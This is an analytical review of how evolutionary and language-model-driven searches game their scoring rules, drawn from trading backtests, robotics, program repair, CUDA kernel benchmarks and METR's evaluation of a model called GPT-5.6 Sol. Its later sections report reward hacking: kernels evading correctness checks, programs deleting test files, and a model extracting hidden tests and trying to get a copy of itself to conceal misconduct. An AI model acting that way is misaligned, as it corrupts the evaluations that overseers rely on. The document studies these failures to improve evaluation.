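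In a falling market, the new score can still favour inactivity. Suppose the median share loses 1% and "median performance" means the return on that share. A program that never trades then beats the median on all five shares and scores 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 1, or 0.30. A program that gains 2% overall but beats the median on only four shares scores 0.7 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.8, or 0.254. If the formula measures returns in percent, the ranking reverses, because the second program scores 0.7 × 2 + 0.24, or 1.64. Sharma and Shroff do not give the units, which determine whether return or consistency dominates the score.

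Programs that never traded also appeared after the change. In a search with a fixed prompt, generations 5 to 12 had a return of exactly zero. According to the language model's written reasoning, it kept adding conditions to make the strategy more robust, until no share met them all. A rule from generation 10, printed in simplified form, requires high momentum and a price above its moving average, and even then returns a 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, which presumably means "hold".

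Sharma and Shroff blame the fixed prompt, but trading costs probably contributed too. The hand-written starting program lost an average of 0.78% a day, so a program that did nothing was a large improvement.

Sharma and Shroff's remedy was to evolve the prompt as well. Each prompt's four parts cover how boldly to change the code, what to focus on, what to avoid and how to analyse earlier results. After each search, a second language model reads a progress report and rewrites one part. One rewritten prompt contained an instruction to write structurally diverse strategies that would "bypass the current zero-trade stagnation". Sharma and Shroff report that evolved prompts reduced these failures, but give no counts.

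### A Sharpe ratio of 5.60

The main result is an annualised Sharpe ratio of 5.60 after six rounds of prompt evolution. The table compares it with the other systems' ratios. The last column converts each ratio into a t-statistic by multiplying it by the square root of the test's length in years. The last test lasted 30 trading days and the others 20.

| System | Mean daily return | Daily volatility | Sharpe ratio | Largest drawdown | t-statistic |
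|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting program | −0.78% | 1.06% | −11.75 | 17.56% | −3.3 |
| Neural network (LSTM) | −0.05% | 0.68% | −1.11 | 3.79% | −0.3 |
| Random forest | 0.51% | 1.52% | 5.24 | 7.27% | 1.5 |
| Evolved programs, fixed prompt | 0.10% | 0.29% | 5.71 | 0.42% | 1.6 |
| Evolved programs, evolved prompts | 0.30% | 0.94% | 5.08 | 1.59% | 1.4 |
| Same, six rounds | 0.31% | 0.88% | 5.60 | 1.59% | 1.9 |

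No positive result reaches the customary t-statistic threshold of 2, even without a correction for the number of trials. A Sharpe ratio of 5.60 would be extraordinary over several years, but over 30 days its standard error is about 2.9. One day contributed 2.53 percentage points of the total gain of roughly 9.

The search with a fixed prompt had a slightly higher ratio, 5.71. Sharma and Shroff emphasise that evolved prompts tripled the mean return, from 0.10% to 0.31% a day, but volatility also tripled and the largest drawdown almost quadrupled. An investor could have got much the same result by tripling the fixed-prompt system's positions. The comparison is therefore evidence that prompt evolution produces more active programs, but not that it produces better ones.

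The 5.60 figure also comes from a selected prompt, while the average across the population was 1.21, as Sharma and Shroff acknowledge. The gap is about 1.5 standard errors, roughly what picking the best of ten equally good prompts would produce if their results were independent. The published procedure scores each prompt on the test days and keeps the best, so those days are held out for the programs but are part of the design window for the prompts.

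### Profit after market impact

Kvasiuk and colleagues trained their forecasting model on bitcoin prices from 2022 and 2023, used 2024 as the design window for the search, and held out January to October 2025. Their main fitness function was profit minus an estimate of market impact, the price movement that an order causes.

In their model, an order moves the price in proportion to the square root of its size relative to daily trading volume, which they set at $2 billion. The cost is this price movement times the size of the order, so it grows with size to the power of 1.5. An order four times as large costs eight times as much. Suppose a signal is worth 0.01% after fees, and ignore any lasting effect of earlier orders:

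| Order | Profit without impact | Impact cost | Profit after impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| $25,000 | $2.50 | $1.33 | $1.17 |
| $40,000 | $4.00 | $2.68 | $1.32 |
| $100,000 | $10.00 | $10.61 | −$0.61 |

A frictionless backtest would rank the largest order first, although that order loses money once market impact is included. With impact, the best order is about $40,000. Mutations that enlarge positions would raise a frictionless score at every step, whether or not the forecasts improved.

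Kvasiuk and colleagues chose not to use the Sharpe ratio because a program can raise it by trading only on its strongest signals or sitting out noisy periods. They worried the search would produce programs that trade too little. Profit after impact instead favors programs that trade more, and volume did rise sharply. The last column of the table gives average daily profit in 2025 as a share of the 2024 average.

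| Evolved part | Volume, 2024 | Profit, 2024 | Profit, 2025 | Sharpe, 2024 | Sharpe, 2025 | Daily profit kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | $0.5bn | $83,000 | $47,000 | 4.81 | 3.82 | 73% |
| Target position | $3.3bn | $533,000 | $271,000 | 4.83 | 4.45 | 66% |
| Order placement | $10.3bn | $2,238,000 | $1,205,000 | 6.49 | 5.12 | 70% |
| Both | $4.4bn | $973,000 | $473,000 | 6.51 | 5.11 | 63% |
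| Both, plus forecast features | $7.3bn | $1,855,000 | $724,000 | 8.85 | 5.65 | 50% |
| Target and orders, by Claude Code | $4.7bn | $584,000 | $340,000 | 4.91 | 3.54 | 75% |

To separate skill from trading volume, Kvasiuk and colleagues calculated what the baseline would have earned if it had traded as much as each evolved program. On held-out data, the evolved programs in their own system earned between 1.2 and 2.9 times that amount. The programs' Sharpe ratios, which do not rise with position size, also improved.

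The last row comes from a comparison with Claude Code, a coding agent that made 200 proposals in sequence and kept a record of every earlier idea and its score. Its best program earned seven times the baseline's held-out profit with a lower Sharpe ratio. Under the same impact model, the baseline would have earned about $290,000 at this program's trading volume, so most of the gain came from trading more. The method was also sensitive to the prompt's wording, since another run of the same length with a slightly different prompt raised held-out profit by only 44%, compared with 627% in this run.

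### Better forecasts, lower profit

Claude Code also searched for better forecast features, this time scored by R² at a ten-minute horizon. On held-out data, R² rose from 0.0017 to 0.0091. But when Kvasiuk and colleagues put the new forecasts into the baseline strategy, its held-out result fell from a $46,791 profit to a $27,191 loss.

They explain that the strategy's settings no longer suited the forecasts, which now varied 5.4 times as much. In their simplified code, a strategy with no position buys or sells only if the forecast exceeds about 0.005% in either direction, its allowance for fees. This threshold was about 1.6 standard deviations of the old forecasts but only 0.3 of the new ones. If forecasts are normally distributed, the strategy went from acting on about 12% of minutes to 77%. R² measures only how accurate the forecasts are, not how the strategy uses them.

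Kvasiuk and colleagues then retuned eight trading settings, such as position size and order price, in 120 trials on 2024 data. The table also includes the features that their own system, MadEvolve, evolved in a separate run.

| Forecast features | R² | Profit, default settings | Profit, retuned | Sharpe, retuned | Largest drawdown, retuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.0017 | $46,791 | $103,089 | 4.15 | $16,782 |
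| MadEvolve | 0.0034 | $27,842 | $159,967 | 4.15 | $87,866 |
| Claude Code | 0.0091 | −$27,191 | $235,419 | 5.27 | $20,146 |

All figures are for held-out data. Better forecasts went with lower profit under the default settings but with higher profit after retuning. The new features therefore seem to contain useful information, but a designer who had tested them only in the old strategy would have rejected them. Retuning also raised the baseline's profit from $46,791 to $103,089, so the fair comparison for the new features' retuned profit of $235,419 is the retuned baseline.

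The first two retuned systems have the same Sharpe ratio, but one has a drawdown more than five times as large. This can happen because the Sharpe ratio does not depend on the order of returns. Suppose a strategy has six monthly gains of $3 and six monthly losses of $1. Its largest drawdown is $1 if the losses alternate with the gains and $6 if they arrive together, but its Sharpe ratio is the same either way.

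Kvasiuk and colleagues call the $57,000 difference in profit between these two systems the economically relevant comparison. However, with positions about 55% larger, the baseline would have earned the same $160,000 with a drawdown of about $26,000, ignoring the extra market impact. An investor who cares about drawdown would prefer the scaled-up baseline.

### Could the gains be luck?

Kvasiuk and colleagues argue that luck cannot explain their results, partly because the gains carried over to data from 2025, which the search did not use for selection. In the run that evolved features and strategy together, held-out profit rose from $47,000 to $724,000 during the search, whereas luck alone would have left it flat or falling.

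The second reason is a calculation for the same run, which assumes that a search without skill draws 335 results at random around the baseline's 2024 profit of $82,600. Kvasiuk and colleagues estimate the standard deviation of each result at $17,200, the baseline's profit divided by its Sharpe ratio. The expected best of N draws is at most √(2 ln N) standard deviations above the average, so the best result of such a search would average at most about $141,000. The winner made $1,855,000, which is 103 standard deviations above the baseline, and in 2025 it was 45 standard deviations above.

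These figures greatly overstate the evidence, because the $17,200 comes from a strategy that traded about one fifteenth of the winner's volume, and larger positions produce larger swings. Dividing the winner's own profit by its Sharpe ratio gives a standard deviation of about $210,000.

The Sharpe ratios offer a fairer comparison. In 2024 the winner scored 8.85 and the baseline 4.81. The standard error over one year is about 1, so the gap is about 4 standard errors, not 103. The figure of 335 appears to count generations, while the run scored 743 programs. With the original standard deviation, this correction raises the ceiling only from $141,000 to $145,000. But if all 743 programs were independent and no better than the baseline, the best would be expected to beat it by about 3.2 standard errors through luck alone. The design window alone is therefore much weaker evidence than Kvasiuk and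 colleagues suggest. Luck probably contributed less than that, because the programs shared much of their code and the search selected on profit, not on the Sharpe ratio.

The held-out results need no correction for the number of programs. The winner's ratio of 5.65 over 283 days corresponds to a t-statistic of about 5, so its profit in the simulator is very unlikely to be due to chance. Its improvement of 1.8 over the baseline's ratio is less certain, because each ratio has a standard error of about 1.1. Some of the rise in held-out profit also came from trading more, since by Kvasiuk and colleagues' method the baseline would have earned about $380,000 at the winner's volume.

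The baseline can also serve as a control, because the search did not select it. Its daily profit in 2025 was 73% of the 2024 level, which suggests that 2025 was a harder year. For evolved order placement the figure was 70%, so luck seems to have added little to its score. For the joint evolution of features and strategy it was only 50%. This is consistent with a larger search space allowing more luck, but a complex program may also suffer more when the market changes.

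Kvasiuk and colleagues limited the number of adjustable parameters after pilot runs did well on the design window but failed out of sample. If those failures occurred on the 2025 data, the held-out window influenced the method.

### Orders that always fill

A more serious possibility is a fault in the evaluator. The simulator fills a buy order completely, at its limit price, whenever the lowest price of the minute is below that limit. It uses prices combined from several exchanges. If bitcoin trades at $100,000 on one exchange and briefly at $99,980 on another, a buy order at $99,990 on the first exchange would stay unfilled. The simulator would fill it anyway and record a gain of $10 when the combined price returned to $100,000.

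Testing on the held-out 2025 prices can't reveal this fault because they come from the same source. Kvasiuk and colleagues attribute their unusually high R² values to artificial patterns in the combined data, and do not expect their figures to hold on a real exchange. The baseline's Sharpe ratio of about 4 also looks too high for a simple regression on recent returns. The largest profits came from evolving order placement, the part of the strategy most directly exposed to the rule for filling orders.

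The language model could edit only marked sections of the code, so it could not change the simulator or the profit calculation. This prevents one kind of cheating, but a program can still profit from an unrealistic assumption without changing any protected code.

### A grid that keeps different strategies

Yun, Lee and Jeon (2025), in *QuantEvolve*, evolved strategies for six large American technology and car companies, including Apple, Nvidia and Tesla. Their fitness function is

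score = Sharpe ratio + information ratio + maximum drawdown

The information ratio is the average return above a benchmark divided by the standard deviation of that difference. Drawdown enters the score as a negative fraction, so a 30% loss counts as −0.3. Yun and colleagues say that equal weights avoid overemphasising any one measure, but in their main test drawdown had little influence on the ranking because it varied much less than the other two measures. Across the strategies and comparison portfolios, drawdown varied by only 0.10, compared with 0.53 for the Sharpe ratio and 0.84 for the information ratio.

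The benchmark term penalizes holding cash when shares are rising. The benchmark, a portfolio of the same six companies, had a Sharpe ratio of 0.99 over the test period with a risk-free rate of zero, so cash would have had an information ratio of −0.99. With no returns and no drawdown, its total score would also have been −0.99.

Yun and colleagues use a grid in addition to this score to select strategies. They sort strategies by type, trading frequency, drawdown and several measures of return, and keep only the best one in each cell. A strategy that rarely trades competes with similar ones and can't displace an active strategy in another cell. The grid is an alternative to adding a frequency term to the score, which would require the designer to decide how many points a trade is worth.

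With 16 divisions on each scale, the held-out Sharpe ratio reached 1.52 after 150 generations. It fell from 1.24 to 1.12 with one division, which makes all strategies compete directly, and to 1.06 with four. Yun and colleagues suggest that a varied population reduces overfitting. The pattern is plausible, but the test covers only three years, so each ratio has a standard error of about 0.6. The best simple comparison portfolio, which balanced risk across the six shares, reached 1.22.

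The experiments on futures, which are contracts to trade at a later date, show how test data can lose its independence. The search ran for 100 generations, but generation 20 did best on the test data, and later strategies became more complex and did worse. Yun and colleagues present generation 20 as the result, with a return of 37.4% and a Sharpe ratio of 1.03. If they chose generation 20 because of its test results, those results no longer estimate performance on new data. The advantage is tiny in any case, since the better of the two buy-and-hold comparisons had a Sharpe ratio of 0.97.

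Yun and colleagues acknowledge that their strategies may suffer from data snooping, a bias that comes from repeated testing on the same data. They also list the small number of assets, the short periods and the simple comparison strategies as limitations. Another problem is that the language models' training text probably covers much of the test period, including the rise of Nvidia. The models were released in 2025, and the test data runs from August 2022 to July 2025.

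### Penalties for complexity and imitation

Language models know the standard trading ideas, so they tend to propose them again. Tang, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaAgent*, argue that this makes their discoveries short-lived, because many investors already trade on the same signals. Their system evolves factors, which are formulas that forecast share returns, and subtracts a penalty from each factor's forecasting score:

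score = forecasting performance − λ × penalty

The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty, which rises with the formula's length, the number of adjustable parameters, the number of data series it uses and its similarity to known factors. To measure similarity, the computer writes the formula and a known factor as trees and finds the largest branch they share.

This measure of originality is itself a proxy. For example, (close − open) / open and close / open − 1 always give the same number, but their trees share only single elements. A language model could therefore make a familiar factor look original by rearranging the algebra.

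Another term measures how well a factor matches the reasoning behind it. The language model first proposes a hypothesis about the market, then describes a factor, then writes its formula. A language model also judges whether the description fits the hypothesis and whether the formula fits the description. This can catch a formula that is described as measuring trading volume but does not use it, though it cannot establish that the hypothesis is true. Yun and colleagues, whose system also starts from hypotheses, concede that those hypotheses may be explanations invented after the fact.

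As published, the formula adds the score for a good fit to the penalty, so a factor would lose points for matching its hypothesis. The rest of the article describes the opposite, which suggests a misprint. But if the program used the published formula, the search would favour factors that do not match their hypotheses.

Tang and colleagues tested the factors on Chinese and American shares from 2021 to 2024. Their system beat the market index by 11.0% a year in China and 8.7% in America, compared with 5.0% and 2.8% for the best competing methods. Trading costs in the American test were only 0.05% on sales and zero on purchases. If the strategy replaced five of its 50 shares every day, each extra 0.1% in costs per replacement would reduce the annual return by about 2.5 percentage points.

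Tang and colleagues also switched off the penalties, and the share of factors counted as successful fell from 29% to 16%. This is direct evidence that the penalties helped, but they removed all of them together, so the result doesn't show which one mattered. It is also unclear how they defined success, because they say their threshold marks the top 5% of all generated factors, which is hard to reconcile with success rates of 16% and 29%.

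It is also unclear how well Tang and colleagues kept the test period out of the search. The system sends backtest results to the language model after each round, and *AlphaAgent* describes its backtests as covering 2021 to 2024, the same years as the test. If the feedback came from those years, the language model could fit its next factors to the test data. The paper does not discuss this possibility and has no section on limitations.

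## Case reports and simulated markets

The designer of a trading program often can't tell why it scored well, because the returns look much the same whether they come from skill, luck or a faulty backtest. Winners are easier to inspect in other uses of evolutionary search, where anyone can watch a simulated robot move or run a repaired program and look at its output. Case reports from these fields therefore show clearly how failures happen, but not how often. Readers can learn almost nothing from them about selection luck, because a lucky winner does nothing visibly odd.

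### Scores that left something out

Peter Krcah wanted to breed virtual creatures that could jump as high as possible. As Lehman and colleagues recount, he first scored each creature by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached. Most runs produced creatures about 15 cm tall that jumped about 7 cm, but some produced a tall tower that never moved. A motionless tower 40 cm tall would outscore a small jumper, because its centre of gravity is at 20 cm and the jumper's would peak at roughly 15 cm.

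Krcah then scored each creature by the height reached by the block that had started closest to the ground. Towers no longer did well, but some very tall creatures scored almost ten times better than before. Each had a heavy head on a long, thin pole. It kicked its foot off the ground and fell head first, which swung the foot, the block being scored, high into the air. Both scores measured what Krcah had specified, so these were formula gaps. A better score might have been the height of the creature's lowest point at each moment, which stays at zero while any part touches the ground.

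GenProg uses genetic programming to repair faulty software and scores each repaired program by the number of tests it passes. Researchers at MIT Lincoln Labs tried it on a buggy sorting program, using tests that checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg produced a version that always returned an empty list, which has no numbers out of order. A test that also checked whether every input number appeared in the output would have rejected it. In another project, the score limited how much processor time a program could use. GenProg met the limit with programs that slept forever, much as a trading program can meet a limit on risk by never trading.

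A user of a commercial program that evolves trading strategies described a similar problem. When the fitness function was the Sharpe ratio, the search returned strategies that made one or two very profitable trades in several years. The user solved the problem by requiring a minimum number of positions.

The discussion never settled the cause of this problem. The Sharpe ratio does not count trades, but the user reported the same problem with other scores, including the number of trades itself, and a second computer with the same fitness function produced strategies that traded often. The backtest settings on the two computers differed, mainly in a flat $1 commission and in interest on idle cash, which only the first computer credited. The interest may have mattered. If the software did not subtract a risk-free return, an account that earned 4% in interest with a standard deviation of 1% would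 have a Sharpe ratio of 4, while an active strategy that earned 8% with a standard deviation of 12% would have a ratio of 0.67. That would not explain the results with the other scores, though.

### Faults in the simulator or the test

In another GenProg experiment, the score compared a program's output with the correct output, which the researchers had stored in text files. After several generations, many programs suddenly had perfect scores, although they were clearly still broken. One candidate had deleted the files, and the test gave full marks when there was nothing to compare. The deletion raised other candidates' scores too, so the score no longer separated good programs from bad ones.

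In 1997, Robert Feldt tried to evolve control software for stopping aircraft on a carrier's deck. A landing aircraft hooks a cable, and the software sets the pressure on two drums that brake the cable. The score favoured low stress on the aircraft, the hook, the cable and the pilot. Feldt expected a long search, but nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers. These programs applied so much force that the number became too large for the computer to store and rolled over to zero, so the simulator calculated that the pilot had felt no force. In a 16-bit format, for example, the largest whole number is 65,535, so a force of 65,536 units is stored as zero.

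Some simulator faults come from shortcuts that are reasonable for ordinary candidates. Nick Cheney and colleagues evolved soft robots made of small cells, in a simulator that saved computing time by using longer time steps for robots with fewer cells. The search produced robots with only a few cells, whose bottom cells could sink into the ground within one long step before the simulator detected a collision. The simulator then pushed these cells back up, which added energy that the robots used to vibrate across the floor. To fix this, the researchers increased the damping on contact with the ground, raised the minimum robot size and changed the time step calculation.

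Flaws in the data can also let a system score well without learning its task. Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune evolved neural networks to learn which objects were edible and which were poisonous. The best networks ignored most of what they could sense and had almost no internal connections. Food and poison had always alternated, so a network could score well by treating each item as the opposite of the last. Randomising the order solved the problem. A held-out test would not have revealed it if the test had used the same alternating order.

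The blog post *EC surprising us again* (March 2026) describes a student who used a standard genetic algorithm to evolve a virtual soft robot and sent the supervisor a graph of the best score in each generation. The score rose and then levelled off, as it does in a successful search. The supervisor knew the task was tricky and asked for a video, which showed the robot flying away by exploiting a bug in the physics simulation. For a trading rule, the nearest equivalent to the video is a list of individual trades, which might show that every purchase was made at the lowest price of the minute.

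### An artificial market that reacts

In the backtests described so far, the evolved rule's trades don't change the historical prices. Mizuta (2020), in *Does an artificial intelligence perform market manipulation with its own discretion?*, put an evolved trader in a simulated market where its trades could move prices. He wanted to know whether a search for profit would lead to market manipulation (artificially pushing prices up or down to make money) that the designer had not intended.

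The market has one share and 900 ordinary investors, who take turns to place an order for a single share. Each investor forms an expectation of the next return:

expected return = [w₁ × log(fundamental value / price) + w₂ × past return + w₃ × noise] / (w₁ + w₂ + w₃)

The fundamental value is fixed at 10,000. The first term leads investors to expect a fall when the share is overpriced, and the second leads them to expect recent movements to continue. Each investor looks back over a different period and has different random weights, with w₁ and w₃ between 0 and 1 and w₂ between 0 and 100. If the price has risen by 0.1% and is now 0.1% above the fundamental value, an investor with weights of 0.5, 50 and 0.5 expects a further rise of (−0.05% + 5%) / 51, or about 0.1%, ignoring the noise. The investor places an order at a random price around the expected price, so optimism raises the prices of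 both buy and sell orders.

The evolved trader can act once every ten orders, and each time it buys one share, sells one share or does nothing. A candidate in the search is a list of 800 such actions, which contains no rule and receives no information about prices. The score is the profit at the end, with any remaining shares valued at 10,000.

Mizuta started with 10,000 random lists of actions. In each generation, he kept the best 400 unchanged and altered the rest. Each of the rest had a 65% chance of crossover, which replaced it with a copy of one top-400 list that included a stretch of actions from another. Mutation then redrew each action with a probability of 20%. The search ran for 1,500 generations and took 15 million runs of the market. The ordinary investors used the same random numbers every time, so any difference in prices came from the trader's own actions.

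Under the winning list, the trader bought heavily at the start, and the price rose. The trader then bought much less, but the price kept rising because the other investors expected the trend to continue, even though it was already above the share's fundamental value. Later the trader sold its shares at the higher prices. Mizuta calls this "nothing but market manipulation".

For comparison, he repeated the search with prices that did not respond to the trader, as in an ordinary backtest. The price was fixed below the fundamental value, and the winning list mostly bought, as an investor looking for underpriced shares would.

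### Why fixed prices hide manipulation

Mizuta's scoring rule explains the difference. Since it values leftover shares at 10,000 and sets no limit on holdings or short sales, the profit is

profit = sum over purchases of (10,000 − price paid) + sum over sales of (price received − 10,000)

If prices are fixed, each action affects only its own term in the score. The best list of actions buys whenever the price is below 10,000 and sells whenever it is above, and a purchase above 10,000 always lowers the score. If prices respond to trades, the same purchase can raise the price of many later sales and repay its cost several times over. A backtest on historical prices leaves out this effect on later sales, so it does not reward manipulation.

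The trader's own effect on the price does not by itself make manipulation profitable. Suppose a share starts at $100, and the trader's purchases raise the price by one cent per share while its sales lower it by the same amount. The trader buys 100 shares and then sells them.

| Market | Average purchase price | Average sale price | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price fixed at $100 | $100.00 | $100.00 | $0 |
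| Price responds to the trader only | $100.50 | $100.50 | $0 |
| Other investors also follow the trend and add $2 | $100.50 | $102.50 | $200 |

The profit comes from investors who buy because the price has risen. A backtest that charges for market impact, as in the bitcoin experiments, discourages large orders by making them more expensive. But the other traders' orders still come from the historical record, so the backtest doesn't show whether a trader could profit by misleading them.

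A fixed-price backtest does not prove that a rule is harmless. Suppose a fund evolves a rule that buys after a rise and sells a few hours later. On historical prices, it looks like ordinary trend following. But if the fund trades in large amounts, its purchases may prolong the rise and attract other buyers. The backtest cannot show this because its prices do not respond to the fund's trades.

Manipulation in Mizuta's market is a formula gap, because the trader does earn the profit within the simulation, but the score omits the law and any other reason not to profit this way. The gap mattered only in the more realistic simulator. A designer who corrects an evaluator fault by letting prices respond to trades may therefore also need to change the score.

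The experiment proves less about actual markets. Mizuta ran the whole search only once, with one set of ordinary investors. The winning list is a timetable for that particular market, so he could not test it on another. He argues that one example is enough to show the possibility exists, which is true of the simulation. But the trader was very large for its market, placing up to one order for every ten placed by all the other investors combined, and those investors were built to follow trends. Like real prices, though, the artificial ones had frequent extreme movements and volatile periods that tended to cluster.

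Mizuta cites the legal scholar Gregory Scopino's argument that, under American rules, people who build a trading system without intending to manipulate the market may not be liable if the system manipulates it anyway. Mizuta suggests that regulators could require builders to prevent such manipulation.

### From a simulated market to real currencies

Dewhurst, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Evolving ab initio trading strategies in heterogeneous environments*, also evolved traders to make a profit in an artificial market, but then tested them on real prices. Each trader was a small neural network with 383 adjustable parameters. Its inputs were the latest changes in the price, in the volume of waiting orders and in its own cash, holdings and profit, and its output determined whether to buy or sell, how much and at what price. The networks competed with six fixed types of trader, including ones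 that traded at random, followed trends or assumed a constant fundamental value.

The computer bred new networks by drawing 17 at random, ranking them by profit and usually keeping one from near the top. It then replaced the other 16 with mutated copies of that network. Dewhurst and colleagues ran this search 100 times. Each run had 100 generations of 24 markets, for a total of 240,000 market simulations. The evolved networks soon became the most profitable type of trader, while the fundamental-value traders, who had done best at the start, became the second-worst.

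The evolved networks also made prices trend. In a random walk, the average squared distance from the starting point grows in proportion to time, so it is 100 times larger after a period 100 times as long. After about ten generations, the average squared distance for prices grew roughly with time to the power of 1.8, which makes it about 4,000 times larger for the same increase in time. Trend followers were the only fixed type that still made money over several later generations. This is compatible with the pattern in Mizuta's market, but Dewhurst and colleagues did not examine whether the networks profited by misleading other traders.

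Dewhurst and colleagues then backtested the best network from each run's tenth generation on real exchange rates of the euro and the pound against the dollar. Data on real waiting orders were too expensive, so they used typical values from the artificial market. They also ignored the price specified in each order and executed every order at the market price. A network that had made money by moving prices in the simulation could not do so in the backtest.

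They selected the five networks with the highest profit on data from 2010 to 2015 and tested them on later data, up to 2019. (The paper gives the start of the test period as 2015 in one place and 2016 in another.) The five made an average of $0.267 per trading episode of about 16 days, clearly more than zero.

Dewhurst and colleagues emphasise that they evolved the networks without real prices, but they then selected the best five using more than five years of real data. That selection is a second search, and it seems to account for much of the result. Without it, the evolved networks did only slightly better than untrained random ones, with an estimated 76% probability that their true average was higher. The published comparison is between the five selected networks and 20 random networks that had not been through the same selection. A fairer control would have been the best five of 100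 random networks, chosen on the same earlier data, because it would show how much the evolution itself contributed.

The backtest also left out transaction costs. Dewhurst and colleagues argue that constant costs matter less as the number of contracts grows. That holds for a fixed fee per order, but the spread between buying and selling prices applies to every contract. At 2.5 pips, the lower of the charges Dempster and Jones used, trading about 1,070 contracts would consume the average profit. A network can trade at each of an episode's 100,000 steps. Dewhurst and colleagues stress that they had not traded with real money and mention the risk that later generations "simply exploit the structure" of the artificial market.

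### Faulty verifiers in code-evolving systems

Evolutionary search can exploit its scoring rule in mathematics as well as in markets, even though a computer can check a mathematical answer. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) applied AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's system for evolving programs with language models, to 67 problems. It matched the best known answer to most of them and improved on several. They also observed what they call a "cheating phenomenon", in which the search exploited flaws in how they had set up a problem.

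One weak point was a verifier that tested a general condition at only some points. Suppose a function must never be negative between 0 and 1, and the verifier checks it at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on. The function (x − 0.1)(x − 0.2) passes because it is zero at 0.1 and 0.2 and positive at every other point tested, but it equals −0.0025 at 0.15. A finer grid would catch this function, but another function could be negative between the new points. Other weak points included cheap language models that gave unreliable answers.

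A separate, exact check of the final result is a stronger remedy. *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026) describes a search for a tighter upper limit on ω, which measures how quickly the work of multiplying two large matrices grows with their size. AlphaEvolve rewrote an optimisation program that took about five hours to run, and the score was the limit the program produced. Ordinary computer arithmetic rounds numbers, so a tiny improvement could be a rounding error. The researchers therefore converted the final solution into exact fractions and recalculated everything, rounding any approximated logarithms so that the limit could not appear lower than it was. They do not report that the search exploited rounding, but this check would have revealed it if it had.

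Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, had less success with its verifier. Its AI CUDA Engineer evolves kernels, small programs that run calculations on a graphics chip. Lange, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *The AI CUDA Engineer*, checked whether a kernel's output matched that of a standard program, then scored its speed. They reported kernels at least as fast as the standard version for 186 of 250 tasks, with a median speedup of 1.52 times among those, and speedups of 50 times or more for some operations.

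Sakana AI announced its "AI CUDA Engineer" on 20 February 2025. Within four days, outside testers had failed to confirm the claimed speedups and the company had issued a statement. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) reports that the system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code that let some kernels avoid the correctness check.

*KernelBench v0.1*, from the Scaling Intelligence Lab, which made the benchmark, describes what may be the same fault. The standard program leaves the right answer in memory, and the computer then gives the same piece of memory to the new kernel for its output. If the new kernel does nothing, the evaluator reads the old answer and marks it correct. If the standard program takes a millisecond and the empty kernel takes a hundredth of a millisecond, the evaluator records a speedup of 100 times. *Towards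 Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (2025), Sakana AI's follow-up paper, reports false speedups of 50 to 120 times from kernels that passed the benchmark's checks, and proposes a more robust benchmark.

Other programs tested on the benchmark called an existing library function instead of using a newly written kernel. Their output was correct and their timing may have been too, so they exploited a gap in the scoring formula, whereas the kernel that did nothing relied on a fault in the evaluator.

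A huge speedup can be legitimate. One of the operations that Lange and colleagues singled out was multiplication by a diagonal matrix, which is zero everywhere off its diagonal. For matrices with n rows and columns, a general method needs n³ multiplications, but a method that skips the zeros needs only n². A false speedup and a legitimate shortcut can therefore produce the same score, and someone has to read the code to tell them apart.

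*Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* is better suited than these reports to measuring how often such failures occur. It analyses thousands of attempts by three leading models to optimise code, and compares the score a model could optimise with its results on held-out tasks.

### A measurement that depends on how cheating counts

METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, ran into the problem in June 2026 while trying to measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test uses over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

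METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol did this more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. In one case, it hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The result depended heavily on how METR treated such attempts:

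| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | more than 270 hours | – |

An example shows why the estimates differ so much. Suppose a model honestly solves six of 20 long tasks, cheats on ten and fails four. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 80% if it counts as success, and 60% if those tasks are left out. The time horizon is the task length at which the success rate is 50%, so it is shorter than these tasks under the first treatment and longer under the other two. Leaving out the cheating attempts also removed all the data for several of METR's most informative long tasks.

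METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. Counting cheating as failure probably understates what the model could do, since it might have solved some of those tasks honestly, while counting it as success gives credit for a different skill. Based on other evidence, METR believed the model was not far ahead of its competitors in software and research tasks. It published the post under a confidentiality agreement that required OpenAI's approval, but says the review did not change its conclusions.

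NIST, the American standards agency, advises that the scoring of an AI evaluation must capture the evaluator's intent and resist gaming. An automatic grader can score honest attempts as the evaluator intended and still be open to gaming.

### Blind variation and reasoning about the score

A random change, rather than a deliberate search for an exploit, led GenProg to a program that deleted the target files and received a perfect score on the test. Random variation can find a loophole that takes one lucky change, or several if each raises the score, but it is very unlikely to find one that requires several specific changes at once. If an exploit needs five changes, each with a one in 1,000 chance, and the first four bring no benefit, a random candidate has a one in 10¹⁵ chance of containing all five. A language model that understands the test can write all five in one attempt.

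In systems such as AlphaEvolve, a language model proposes changes but the evaluator still selects them by score, so an exploit does not prove that the model planned it. In Lange and colleagues' system, a model could have left out a line by mistake and produced a kernel that did nothing. If that kernel passed the check, it would have appeared in later prompts as the fastest example, and other models could have copied it without identifying the cause of its high score.

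The evidence of reasoning is stronger for GPT-5.6 Sol, because METR could read the model's written reasoning and found that it often considered the test environment. OpenAI also told METR about incidents in which the model tried to have another copy of itself conceal evidence of misconduct. The amount of cheating can also depend on the prompt and the exact wording of the tasks, according to METR. METR would be more concerned if a later model showed much less of this behaviour, because that model might have learned to avoid detection.

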